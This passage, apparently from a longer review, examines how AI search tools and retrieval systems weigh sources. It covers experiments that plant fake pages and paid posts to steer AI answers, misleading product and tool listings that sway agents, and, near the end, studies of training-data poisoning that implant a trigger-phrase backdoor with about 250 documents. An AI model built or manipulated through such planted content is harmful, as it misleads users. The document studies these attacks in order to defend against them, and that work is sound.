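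In the calculation above, a single source leaves a claim more likely false than true. A search tool could reasonably report it as one website's claim. Requiring a second source for every claim would exclude a lot of accurate local reporting.

A few planted pages can also outweigh a source that should be better informed. The software company Ahrefs invented a maker of luxury paperweights called Xarumei, gave it an official website and planted conflicting stories about it elsewhere. It then asked eight AI tools 56 questions. According to PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*, nearly all of the tools used the planted stories, even though the official site explicitly denied them. Roger Montti, a search journalist, argued that Ahrefs had misread the significance of its results. Xarumei had no history, so the tools had little basis for trusting its website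 more than the others, and the test might have turned out differently with an established company.

### A made-up concept in ten search tools

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on the live web in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They first gave ten AI search tools 120 questions and recorded 17,211 citations. The tools relied heavily on a few sites. Depending on the tool, the 20 most-cited domains received between 20.5% and 70.8% of the citations, and at least six of the top ten domains let ordinary users post.

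The researchers then posted articles on nine of these sites about three topics: an invented concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented keyboard, and whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained made-up names or numbers so the researchers could recognise its content in an answer. This is the same principle as detecting copies by their shared errors.

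Within seven days, eight of the ten tools had cited the posts about the invented concept. They included all four that mainly serve the English-language web:

| Tool | Answers that cited a post | Answers with a planted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
| Google AI | 15 of 33 | 2 of 33 |
| Perplexity | 13 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
| ChatGPT | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The table counts only answers from the day a tool first cited a post, so it overstates how often someone would have seen the concept during the week. Across all tools, topics and days, 17.5% of answers cited a post and 7.5% contained a planted detail. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* notes that the paper doesn't specify which Google product "Google AI" refers to.

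The posts on the other two topics did much worse, with only three of the ten tools citing each set. Among the English-web tools, Perplexity cited the opinion posts in 4 of 35 answers, and none of the four tools cited the keyboard posts. Tools answering the question about programmers could already draw on plenty of genuine discussion. The keyboard was fictitious, like the concept, but a tool can answer a shopping question by recommending real keyboards. Liu and colleagues changed the topic, the competition and the type of question at once, so they can't say which mattered most.

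Despite these failures, planting usually had some effect in a follow-up. The researchers posted articles about ten more invented topics, and for nine of them, at least one answer cited a post or contained a planted detail. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a planted detail.

The choice of site made more difference than the number of posts. In five matched comparisons, the post on a site that the tools often cited always appeared in answers first. On sites cited less often, the best result required 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations in a week. Posting more on an often-cited site did help. Six invented topics, with between one and 20 posts each, received between 24 and 128 citations each. That is about five times the citations for 20 times the posts, although each total came from a different topic.

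Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research technique. Within half an hour the firm had put 13 posts on five platforms, and an hour later the Chinese tool Doubao cited one of them and repeated planted details. This single purchase gives no success rate, but it shows that a customer can make one claim look like agreement between five platforms for $14. The researchers suggest looking for near-identical posts, closely spaced posting times and accounts that suddenly change subject. They have not tested a detector based on these signs, and an ordinary advertising campaign may leave similar traces.

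### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree about whether volume also explains why chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk. NewsGuard, the rating company, claims that the network steers chatbots towards false stories by flooding the web with them. A 2025 study by Alyukov and colleagues in the *Harvard Misinformation Review* disputes this. According to Guerra and colleagues' summary, the study attributes the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbots' answers to data voids instead.

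If volume explains the Pravda network's influence, the network should affect answers even on subjects that reliable news organisations cover well, and more articles should mean more influence. If data voids explain it, the network's sites should appear mainly in answers to obscure questions, and a few articles might be enough. The planted-page experiments did not involve the Pravda network, but they fit the data-void explanation better. One page was often enough on a subject with no existing coverage, while the opinion posts had little effect on subjects people were already discussing.

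However, the explanations are compatible. A network that publishes about thousands of obscure subjects will be almost the only source on some of them, even if nobody chose those subjects deliberately. The measured rate will also depend on which questions an auditor asks, as with NewsGuard's test of election answers.

If a chatbot is counting hundreds of copies as separate sources, its developer should group the copies and count them as one source. That won't help when the propaganda site is the only source. In that case, the chatbot could warn the user or decline to answer, or a reliable organisation could publish accurate information that the chatbot can find.

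### Google's spam policy

Google told the BBC that data voids can lead to poorer results and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases. Then, on 15 May 2026, it clarified that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses in its search engine. Google may therefore penalise a page written to mislead AI Overviews, but it first has to recognise the page. Liu and colleagues ran their tests in March and April, so their results can't show whether the clarification had any effect.

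Google's policy also applies only to its own search engine. In the experiment with invented statistics, Google removed nearly all of the pages from its index within the first month, but according to the author, ChatGPT and other language models went on citing them for seven months.

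## How AI systems weigh sources when they search

An AI search tool answers a question in four steps. It searches for relevant pages, ranks them, passes the top few to a language model, and has the model write an answer, usually with citations. A developer can use grades at any step. The tool can limit its search to well-graded sources, move doubtful pages down the ranking, tell the model which pages to doubt, or check the citations in the finished answer. Without grades, the model has to judge the pages itself.

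### Multiplying relevance by a source weight

Many retrieval systems rank pages only by how closely their embeddings match the embedding of the question. A simple correction multiplies this similarity score by a weight for the source:

score = similarity × source weight

Suppose an unreliable page has a similarity of 0.90 and a clinical guideline has 0.70. The unreliable page ranks higher by similarity alone. If the system multiplies each similarity by a source weight, 0.5 for the page and 0.95 for the guideline, the scores become 0.45 and 0.67, and the guideline ranks higher.

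In July 2026, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested this rule in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They used their own judgement to set a weight for each type of source: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. These differences are large enough that a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.50 beats a blog post with 0.90. However, the system reranks only the 15 most similar pages and keeps the best five, which limits how far a barely relevant paper can rise in the ranking.

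The test used 120 health documents and ten questions. On average, the number of relevant pages in the top five rose from 2.4 to 3.6 (a precision@5 of 0.48 and 0.72). A page counted as relevant as long as it was on the right topic, so this result doesn't show that the pages were more accurate.

The researchers had written ten of the documents to resemble the questions while making false medical claims. The rule lowered these documents' share of the top five only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.28. Their share fell for four questions and rose for two.

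This small improvement also depended on accurate labels, since every planted document carried a low-weight label such as "AI-generated". If an attacker could get the "government" label for a false page with a similarity of 0.90, the page would score 0.81, higher than the guideline. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that false labels could defeat the method, and they call their results exploratory because they had only ten questions. A tool that looks up a page's domain in a list of ratings would be harder to fool than one that accepts the page's description of itself.

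A system can also adjust how much weight it gives each source as it answers questions. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that raises a source's score when the source contributes to a correct answer and lowers it when the source contributes to a wrong one. The change is larger if the source had more influence on the answer. The system chooses which sources to search using a second score, which measures how often the model actually uses a source's pages.

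In simulations with six sources and two small Llama models, the system with source scores performed 10.7% better than one without them. The questions had known answers, whereas real users often can't tell whether an answer is right. The system keeps its scores on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can secretly alter, but people can still submit false feedback.

### Labelling pages for the model

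Reranking affects which pages the model reads, but the model may then treat them all alike. Credibility-aware generation adds a label to each page in the prompt: high, medium or low credibility. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, calculate the label from three things:

label = min(max(R − ⌊T/t⌋, 1), S)

R is the page's relevance and S is its source's reliability, both from 1 (low) to 3 (high). T is the page's age when the user asks, and the page loses one level of relevance for every full period t. A highly relevant page from a reliable source therefore drops to medium after one period. A page from an unreliable source always gets a low label, however relevant it is, whereas under the multiplication rule high similarity can make up for a poor source.

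Pan and colleagues tested the labels on 480 multiple-choice questions about recent news. Each question came with real articles, labelled reliable, and fake ones, labelled unreliable. Fakes made up half to three-quarters of the articles. A score of 1 means every answer was right, and guessing among the four options would score about 0.25.

| Model | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.179 | 0.213 |
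| Llama 2 13B | 0.204 | 0.227 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.430 | 0.279 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.204 | 0.315 |
| ChatGPT | 0.231 | 0.408 |
| 7B model trained to use labels | – | 0.442 |
| 13B model trained to use labels | – | 0.483 |
| Mistral 7B trained to use labels | – | 0.613 |

Most of the untrained models did worse than guessing when they had no labels, probably because the fake articles all argued for a particular wrong option. Labels helped ChatGPT a lot and the smaller models somewhat, but made Llama 2 70B much worse.

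To teach models to use the labels, Pan and colleagues created about 15,000 training examples. They gave GPT-3.5 a question, the labelled pages and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account. They then trained smaller models to produce such explanations. The best of these models still got nearly four in ten of the news questions wrong.

The labels in this test were always right about which articles were fake, so the results show that a model can learn to follow labels, not that it can detect false pages. A model trained to follow labels would presumably also be easier to mislead with a wrong one.

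### Reducing attention to doubtful pages

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the grade inside the language model, without training it. When the model produces a word, components called attention heads give each earlier piece of text a weight that determines how much the model draws on it. CrAM reduces the weights on doubtful pages.

It first rescales the pages' credibility scores so the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then multiplies each attention weight by the score of the page it falls on, and scales the results so they add up to 1 again. Suppose a head gives 20% of its attention to the question, 30% each to pages A and B, and 20% to page C, and the pages' credibility scores are 10, 7 and 1. The rescaled scores are 1, 0.67 and 0. The head now gives 29% to the question, 43% to A, 29% to B and nothing to C.

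The rescaling always gives the lowest-scoring page a 0, even if its score is only slightly below the others. If three good pages score 9, 9 and 8, the attention heads that CrAM changes would give the third page no weight.

CrAM changes only the attention heads that contribute most to wrong answers. To find them, Deng and colleagues took 100 questions, each paired with a false page. They blocked one head at a time from attending to that page and measured how much less likely the model became to give the wrong answer. Changing every head worked less well. On one question set, Llama 3 8B's accuracy was 51.5% when CrAM changed every head and 64.4% when it changed only the selected ones.

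For the main test, the researchers gave each model four Wikipedia pages and one false page written by GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. GPT-3.5 also supplied the credibility scores, except in the last row.

| Pages and defence | Qwen1.5 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pages | 28.0 | 50.4 | 55.7 |
| Four Wikipedia pages only | 55.3 | 62.5 | 64.3 |
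| False page added, no defence | 25.0 | 28.0 | 36.8 |
| Scores shown in the prompt | 29.7 | 20.5 | 49.5 |
| Low-scoring pages removed | 49.5 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| CrAM | 52.1 | 56.2 | 62.2 |
| CrAM with perfect scores | 52.9 | 59.9 | 64.4 |

One false page among five made every model less accurate than it was with no pages. CrAM recovered most of the loss, but so did removing the low-scoring pages. Across this and a second question set, CrAM beat removal by only 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from having good scores rather than from how they were applied.

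Good scores may have been unusually easy to get in this test. The true pages came from Wikipedia and the false ones imitated news articles, so the grader might have distinguished them by style. CrAM also requires access to a model's internal workings, which companies that sell the use of their models usually don't provide.

### Grading single statements

Later work has tried to improve the scores. CrEst, a method by Adila and colleagues, estimates them from agreement between pages before adjusting the model's attention. In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that CrAM gives a whole page one score. If nine statements on a page are true and one is false, a high score lets the false one through and a low score discards the nine true ones.

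The system breaks each page into short statements with a subject, a relationship and an object, such as (the bridge, opened in, 1871). A language model rates the credibility of each statement in advance. To answer a question, the system combines each statement's rating with its relevance and builds a chain of statements. The credibility ratings matter most for questions that require several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born, because one false statement early in the chain can make the answer wrong.

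Jiang and colleagues report that the system beat earlier methods on three sets of such questions with added misinformation. But the credibility ratings, like DataMan's accuracy ratings, are limited by what the language model knows.

### One false article at the top

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested how well models judge search results without source grades. They used GPT-5 to create four small imitation webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, 43% of which had low credibility by design. The people, laws and organisations were invented, so a model couldn't answer from memory. The researchers also removed any question that GPT-5 answered correctly at least twice in four attempts without searching.

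This left 587 questions. Six OpenAI models answered each one ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with a false article at the top of the first set of results. They could search and read articles in up to 100 rounds, and were told to be sceptical and to compare sources.

One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that didn't exist and described the correct figure as a common mistake.

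| Model | Ordinary search | False article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The models rarely searched more in response to the conflict. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls under ordinary conditions and 6.61 with the false article. In some attempts at the penalty question, it read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

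The models also had to state their confidence, from 0 to 100%. A well-calibrated model is right about nine times in ten when its stated confidence is 90%. In this test, confidence stayed high while accuracy fell sharply. In one attempt, GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article and gave the wrong penalty with 90% confidence. A developer therefore couldn't rely on low confidence to identify the answers that needed checking.

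People who used the same search tool were right 98% of the time under ordinary conditions and 93% with the false article. This shows that the questions were answerable, and Shah and Ozgur present it as a check of that, not as a general comparison between people and models. The sample was only 50 questions from one of the four webs, and each question came up twice, once under each condition, so people may have remembered some answers.

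The experiment doesn't show how much the article's position mattered, because it didn't test the same article in fifth place. Some of the effect may have come from the article being persuasive and directly addressing the question. The task also seems to have been unusually hard for models for reasons unrelated to the false article, since o4-mini and o1-mini failed almost completely under ordinary conditions.

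Yao and colleagues found that models can judge the standing of many real sites from their names, but no model could know the reputation of a site that Shah and Ozgur had invented. The results are therefore most relevant to unfamiliar sites. The invented articles may also have been more alike in style than real web pages, which would make the unreliable ones harder to recognise.

### A test of newer models

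The newest model in that experiment, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested six models available in early October 2026 on a different task. Hagar asked them five questions about the US midterm elections and gave them ten real search results for each. Nine came from publishers across the political spectrum, and the other promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. He shuffled the results and repeated each question ten times.

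The three OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, never cited the false articles. Claude Fable 5.1 cited them in 6% of its answers, Claude Opus 5.5 in 24% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 26%.

Part of this difference comes from how many sources the models cited. On average, the Claude models cited 6.4 to 7.3 of the ten results, and the OpenAI models 2.6 to 3.1. If they had chosen at random, the Claude models would have cited the false article in roughly two-thirds of their answers and the OpenAI models in more than a quarter. All six therefore seem to have discounted it. An answer may also mention a false claim in order to reject it, so a citation isn't necessarily an endorsement.

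Hagar then added one sentence about the user, as if the system had remembered it from an earlier conversation. When the sentence said that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, Opus 5.5 cited the false articles in 54% of its answers. The changes for Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 were not statistically significant, and the OpenAI models still never cited the false articles.

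A sentence saying the user liked a particular publisher had a more consistent effect. The publisher's chance of being among the first three sources cited rose by 33 to 39 percentage points. The user may want this, but it means a model's choice of sources can depend on the user's taste as well as on reliability.

These results are more encouraging than Shah and Ozgur's, but they don't show that newer models would pass the earlier test. Hagar didn't measure whether the answers were correct, and he didn't always put the false article first. His articles also came from real publishers, so the models may have recognised the unreliable ones.

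### Suitable sources, inaccurate citations

A model can choose a poor source, or choose a good one and misreport it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) checked 761,495 citations for both failures. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects such as medicine, law and programming, and put them to ten models from five companies, all with web search. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged each citation. Its judgements agreed well with people's on samples of 200.

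The study found that 30.6% of the citations misreported their source. It also assessed whether the type of source suited the subject. A personal blog, for example, might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. By this standard, 27.1% of the citations were unsuitable. For most models, the rate was nearly twice as high on subjects where mistakes can do serious harm, such as health and finance, as on other subjects.

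| Model | Unsuitable source | Misreported source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 30.1% | 12.3% |

GPT-5 favoured strong sources. It took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions, compared with an average of 17.5% across all ten models. Its main weakness was that it reported its sources much less accurately than Claude Haiku, which used many more blogs. A user who checked only the names of GPT-5's sources would have missed this.

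Models from the same company had similar results. Seo and colleagues think this is mainly because they share a search system. If so, a developer might improve the sources without changing the model. But a company's models may also have similar training, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

The paper says that up to 96% of users would meet at least one misleading citation, though it also gives the figure as 90%. Such a high figure is almost inevitable when answers have many citations, even though the failure rates for single citations are lower. At the average failure rates, including 5.1% for sources whose purpose didn't fit the question, an answer with seven citations would have about a 99% chance of at least one failure if failures were independent.

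The measured rate of misreporting may be too high. The researchers could download only 58.3% of the cited pages, and their copies may have differed from what the models saw. If a page had changed or its text had not loaded properly, an accurate citation could look invented. The researchers consider their rates conservative because many of the missing pages were forums, but that argument applies better to the rate of unsuitable sources than to the rate of misreporting.

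### Sellers' claims about products

Sellers write much of the text that an agent reads when it chooses a product. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured how strongly such text influences the choice. The researchers showed models two headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them, such as a claim of expert approval, a statement that only a few were left, or the number of earlier buyers.

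The researchers then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They used the size of that increase to measure how strongly the sentence influenced the model's choice. For example, if a model chose the product 60% of the time at a 12% increase and 30% of the time at 18%, it would choose the product half the time at an increase of about 14%.

This method shows differences that a simple count of choices would miss. Six of the tested sentences won at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. For $100 headphones, that is a range of $1.60 to $21.40.

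Some of this influence may be reasonable. If 10,000 people really had chosen a product, that would be some evidence in its favour, although the models had only the seller's claim that they had. The effect of wording the same fact differently is harder to defend. The models preferred a product whose listing said that nine out of ten buyers kept it to one whose listing said that one in ten returned it, and this was one of the strongest effects in the study.

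Some models were more susceptible than others. Jev, a model that gives the probability of each choice instead of writing text, resisted most of the sentences but not the strongest claims about the number of buyers. The full set of tests ran only on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The products in the experiment were also otherwise identical, whereas real products usually differ in ways that give an agent better reasons to choose.

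### Praise in tool listings

The agent that installed Silverfort's test skill relied on a score that included forged downloads. A tool's description, usually written by its provider, can also sway an agent. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, pairs of tool listings and had them choose one from each pair for a task. Some listings included praise that nobody could check, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool".

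Combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. One superlative worked about as well as a specification an agent could verify. The order of the tools mattered even more. When the listings were identical, the models chose the first tool about 86% of the time.

Choosing the more praised of two equally good tools does no harm. The more serious failures came when the praised tool couldn't do the job because a numerical limit was too low. The rate at which nano chose such a tool rose from 16% without praise to 51% with all four kinds of praise. For mini, it rose from 0% to 21%.

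The mistakes were most common when the numbers were harder to compare. Nano had to choose a tool for a 300-megabyte file, and the options had limits of 5 megabytes and 2 gigabytes. It chose the 5-megabyte tool in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. When the task was to email 120 people and the limits were 3 and 500 recipients, praise raised the error rate from 0% to 20%.

In other cases, praise made little or no difference. The models never chose a tool that didn't cover the right region or language, and praise hardly ever led them to choose one that asked for unnecessary access to data. In an earlier exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly responded to any single kind of praise, though it still chose listings full of sales language 68% of the time. It also preferred the second listing to the first, so moving a good tool to the top wouldn't help every agent.

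Warning the models that some tools belonged to commercial partners changed the choices of only one of the five, Claude. A "Sponsored" label worked better, reducing choices of the promoted tool by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models.

The most effective change was to put each tool's limits in separate fields and remove the sales text. Nano then chose the capable tool 88% of the time, compared with 49% when the limits and praise were mixed in ordinary sentences. Wang also suggests that hubs randomise the order of listings. These results come mainly from two small models, and Wang calls them provisional because independent ratings of the praise phrases are not yet complete. The fields would also need checking, because a provider can enter false limits as easily as false praise.

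## Combining the signals into one grade, and testing it

A system that must accept, reject or rank an item needs a single result, so its developer has to combine the scores for credibility, sentiment and popularity. The rule for combining them determines whether a high score on one signal can make up for a low score on another.

### Averages, products and gates

Suppose a grader gives each item three scores from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average:

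G = 0.4 × credibility + 0.3 × sentiment + 0.3 × popularity

A malicious item with forged reviews and downloads scores 0.2 for credibility, 0.9 for sentiment and 1.0 for popularity. A sound item from an established source scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Another sound item comes from a new publisher, so the grader gives it a default credibility of 0.35. It scores 0.8 for sentiment and 0.1 for popularity.

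| Rule | Forged | Established | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Product of all three scores | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Product of credibility and sentiment | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Average, if credibility is at least 0.5 | Rejected | 0.60 | Rejected |

The weighted average ranks the forged item first. With these weights, raising popularity from 0 to 1 adds as much to the grade as raising credibility by 0.75, and the ClawHub tests showed how quickly someone can forge a download count. If credibility has more than 44% of the total weight and the other two signals split the rest equally, the established item ranks first. But that threshold applies only to these two items.

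Multiplying the scores still ranks the forged item first here. Multiplication seems safer because one low score pulls down the whole grade, but this also penalises the established item for having few users. Leaving popularity out of the multiplication corrects the order. Multiplication therefore suits signals for which a low score is a real reason for distrust, and low popularity usually isn't one.

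The gate stops the forged item however popular it appears, but it also rejects the new publisher's item, even with good reviews. The result depends on the default score for unknown sources. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, who multiplied relevance by a source weight, gave unknown sources 0.35 and user-generated pages 0.40. In their system, a new local newspaper that nobody had classified would rank below an equally relevant forum post.

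A developer could reduce this problem by holding items from unknown sources for review instead of rejecting them. Reviewing them takes staff time and delays news from new outlets.

A gate also doesn't stop forged signals from raising the grade of an item that passes it. If an attacker buys an expired domain that still has a credibility of 0.5, the forged item's average rises to 0.77, above the established item's 0.60. Signals that are easy to forge should therefore have little weight even when a gate is used.

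### A published formula

*CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) combines a weighted average with a gate to grade 2,672 web domains, almost all of which have known credibility problems. A domain's category, such as "fake", "satire" or "mixed", has a weight of 0.50. A credibility score from an existing index and the number of fact-checks linked to the domain have weights of 0.15 each. Popularity and age have 0.05 each, so popularity can change a grade by no more than 0.05. (The published weights add up to only 0.90.) If a signal is missing, its weight goes to the category, so a site doesn't lose points just because it has no popularity rank.

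The gate uses Google Safe Browsing, a service that detects malware and deceptive sites. A domain that the service flags can't score above 0.05, whatever its other signals. The service flagged only two of the 2,672 domains, so a malware check and a list of unreliable publishers can't replace each other.

The average counts some evidence twice. About three-quarters of the domains come from an index built on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, and that index usually supplies both the category and the extra credibility score. If Media Bias/Fact Check is wrong about a site, both signals will be wrong.

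### Learning the combination

Developers can also learn the weights from examples with known grades. *RAVE* (2025), a method for finding claims that someone could check, scores a search result as 0.6 × relevance + 0.4 × source credibility. The two weights sum to 1, so *RAVE* has only one to learn, which was chosen by trying several values on a development set. Credibility runs from 0.4 to 1.0, so a result from the worst-rated site outscores one from the best-rated site if its relevance is more than 0.4 higher.

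In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger model on the text of websites, the links between them and how these changed from month to month. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions differed from expert ratings by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.162 for an earlier method. Using all three kinds of information worked best.

Fitting weights doesn't always help much. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) combines 23 sets of scores for the quality of research papers. Fitted weights raised agreement with reference scores only a little, and in some test runs agreement was much lower. A plain mean was safer and needs no reference scores.

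Learned weights can also become outdated. If popularity predicted quality when the developer collected the examples, the model will keep giving higher grades for popularity even after people start buying downloads to inflate it.

A learned combination of signals can help grade new sources if it relies on what they publish. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) graded 300 news and information sites without showing the model the sites' names. A language model checked each article against web search results and looked for bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. A decision tree, in effect a series of learned gates, then turned the results into a grade for the site.

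Recent articles count for more. An article's weight is

1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

Suppose a site published 100 accurate articles in 2023 and, after a sale, 20 false ones in 2026. The weights count the old articles as 25 and the new ones as 20, which raises the false share from 17% to 44%. When the researchers predicted only how factual each site was, these weights raised accuracy from 90% to 95%. An earlier method that relied more on what the language model had learned in training reached 85%, and most of its errors were on the 30 sites that had appeared after the model's release.

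This approach still needs a site to publish enough articles to judge. It also needs far more computation than looking up a rating, because a program has to search for evidence on every article.

### What a 90% success rate lets through

Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are harmful, and a grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 585 items, of which only 90 are harmful, and misses 10 harmful items. The table compares this with a hypothetical stricter setting that catches 99% of harmful items but wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones.

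| | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items caught | 90 | 99 |
| Harmless items flagged | 495 | 1,980 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 15% | 5% |
| Harmful items let through | 10 | 1 |

The stricter setting catches nine more harmful items and blocks 1,485 more harmless ones, or 165 for each extra catch. It is worth using only if missing a harmful item is more than 165 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That may well be true of a skill that can steal passwords, but is rarely true of a badly written web page in a training set.

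Training data needs more caution if someone has planted pages on purpose. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind so far. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

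A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text, so a filter that reduces bad pages to a tiny share of the data may still leave enough of them to work.

Ten planted documents would probably have failed in this experiment. But at the error rates above, 250 harmful items would get through in a collection of 250,000, and training collections can contain billions of documents. An attacker could also still get 250 documents past a filter that catches 90% of them by planting about 2,500. That estimate assumes the filter catches each document independently. If the documents resemble each other, it may catch nearly all of them or almost none.

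The planted behaviour was simple and fairly harmless. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same number would work for larger models or more dangerous behaviours. The researchers also didn't test whether the effect would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In one of their smaller experiments, further training on clean data weakened a similar planted behaviour.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports tests in which comments planted in public discussions made models favour one named option over another. After later training on instructions, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. These models are tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue in larger ones.

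Anthropic points out that defenders also have an advantage, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

### What strictness costs in coverage

A developer could avoid many of these risks by using only sources that people have approved. In July 2026, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues measured what an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union might lose by doing this (*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*). Their system answered 287 questions twice, once from the service's archive of about 670 expert-written articles and once by searching the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed most of the answers.

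| | Archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews saying the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

The archive's low coverage rarely led to invented answers. Most answers that failed to address the question said that the archive didn't have enough information. When the archive did cover a question, its answers were often better. Among reviews of answers that addressed the question, 87% rated the archive's answer publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% for the web's.

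Curation probably reduces coverage less than it did in this test, because nobody had updated the archive since 2013. A current archive of the same size would have covered more of the 2026 debate. The two rates of flagged sources also aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag archive articles only for being out of date and web pages only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant.

The developers had tried a milder measure, listing trusted sites in the instructions for web search. When they ran all the questions again with and without the list, 21% of citations went to listed sites with it and 12% without it. A developer who needs to keep certain sources out will therefore have to enforce the restriction in the search tool, not just ask the model to follow it.

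Reliable publishers can also reduce coverage by keeping AI systems out. A site's robots.txt file lists which pages automated visitors may fetch, although compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the files of 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites. It found that 60.0% of the reputable sites banned at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had risen from 23% in September 2023.

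Bans on AI crawlers can change the mix of pages before any grader sees them. Suppose a crawler tries to visit 1,000 reputable sites and 200 misinformation sites, but half of the reputable sites and 5% of the misinformation sites ban it, and it obeys. These rates are close to those for OpenAI's GPTBot in May 2025. The crawler would be left with 500 reputable sites and 190 misinformation sites, raising the misinformation share from 17% to 28%. A grader can't replace the good pages that the crawler never collected, though it can remove some of the bad ones.

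The actual change may be smaller. Some sites enforce bans by refusing to send pages to crawlers, and the two groups differed much less in how often they did this. About a quarter of each group blocked a visitor that identified itself as Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also didn't examine any training sets, and a developer may license articles instead of crawling them.

### Labels that don't depend on the grader

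To test a grader, a developer needs items with known labels, and those labels must not come from the signals the grader uses. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, for example, report that the average reliability of their top results rose from 0.737 to 0.863, but they calculated reliability from the same weights they had used for ranking. As they acknowledge, this isn't independent evidence of an improvement.

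Loth and colleagues report no accuracy test for their formula. Comparing its grades with Media Bias/Fact Check's would prove little, because that rater's opinions already account for much of each grade. Eldifrawi and colleagues also take their labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, but their model judges articles without information about who published them, so their test is less circular, although it still measures agreement with one rater. Kondrup and colleagues took their expert ratings from an existing dataset that combines six sources, which reduces the influence of any single rater.

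It would be better to have at least two people check each item without seeing its grade, and to report how often they agree. Einarsson and colleagues had people examine the cited pages, but two reviewers both flagged a source for only six answers, which is too few to show how consistent the flags were.

The test set also needs a realistic share of bad items, or the results must be corrected for the difference. Eldifrawi and colleagues used equal numbers of sites with low, medium and high credibility. This is a sensible way to get enough examples of each, but precision measured on a balanced set can be misleading. If half the 10,000 items in the earlier example had been harmful, the grader's precision would have been 95% instead of 15%.

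### Results by topic and language

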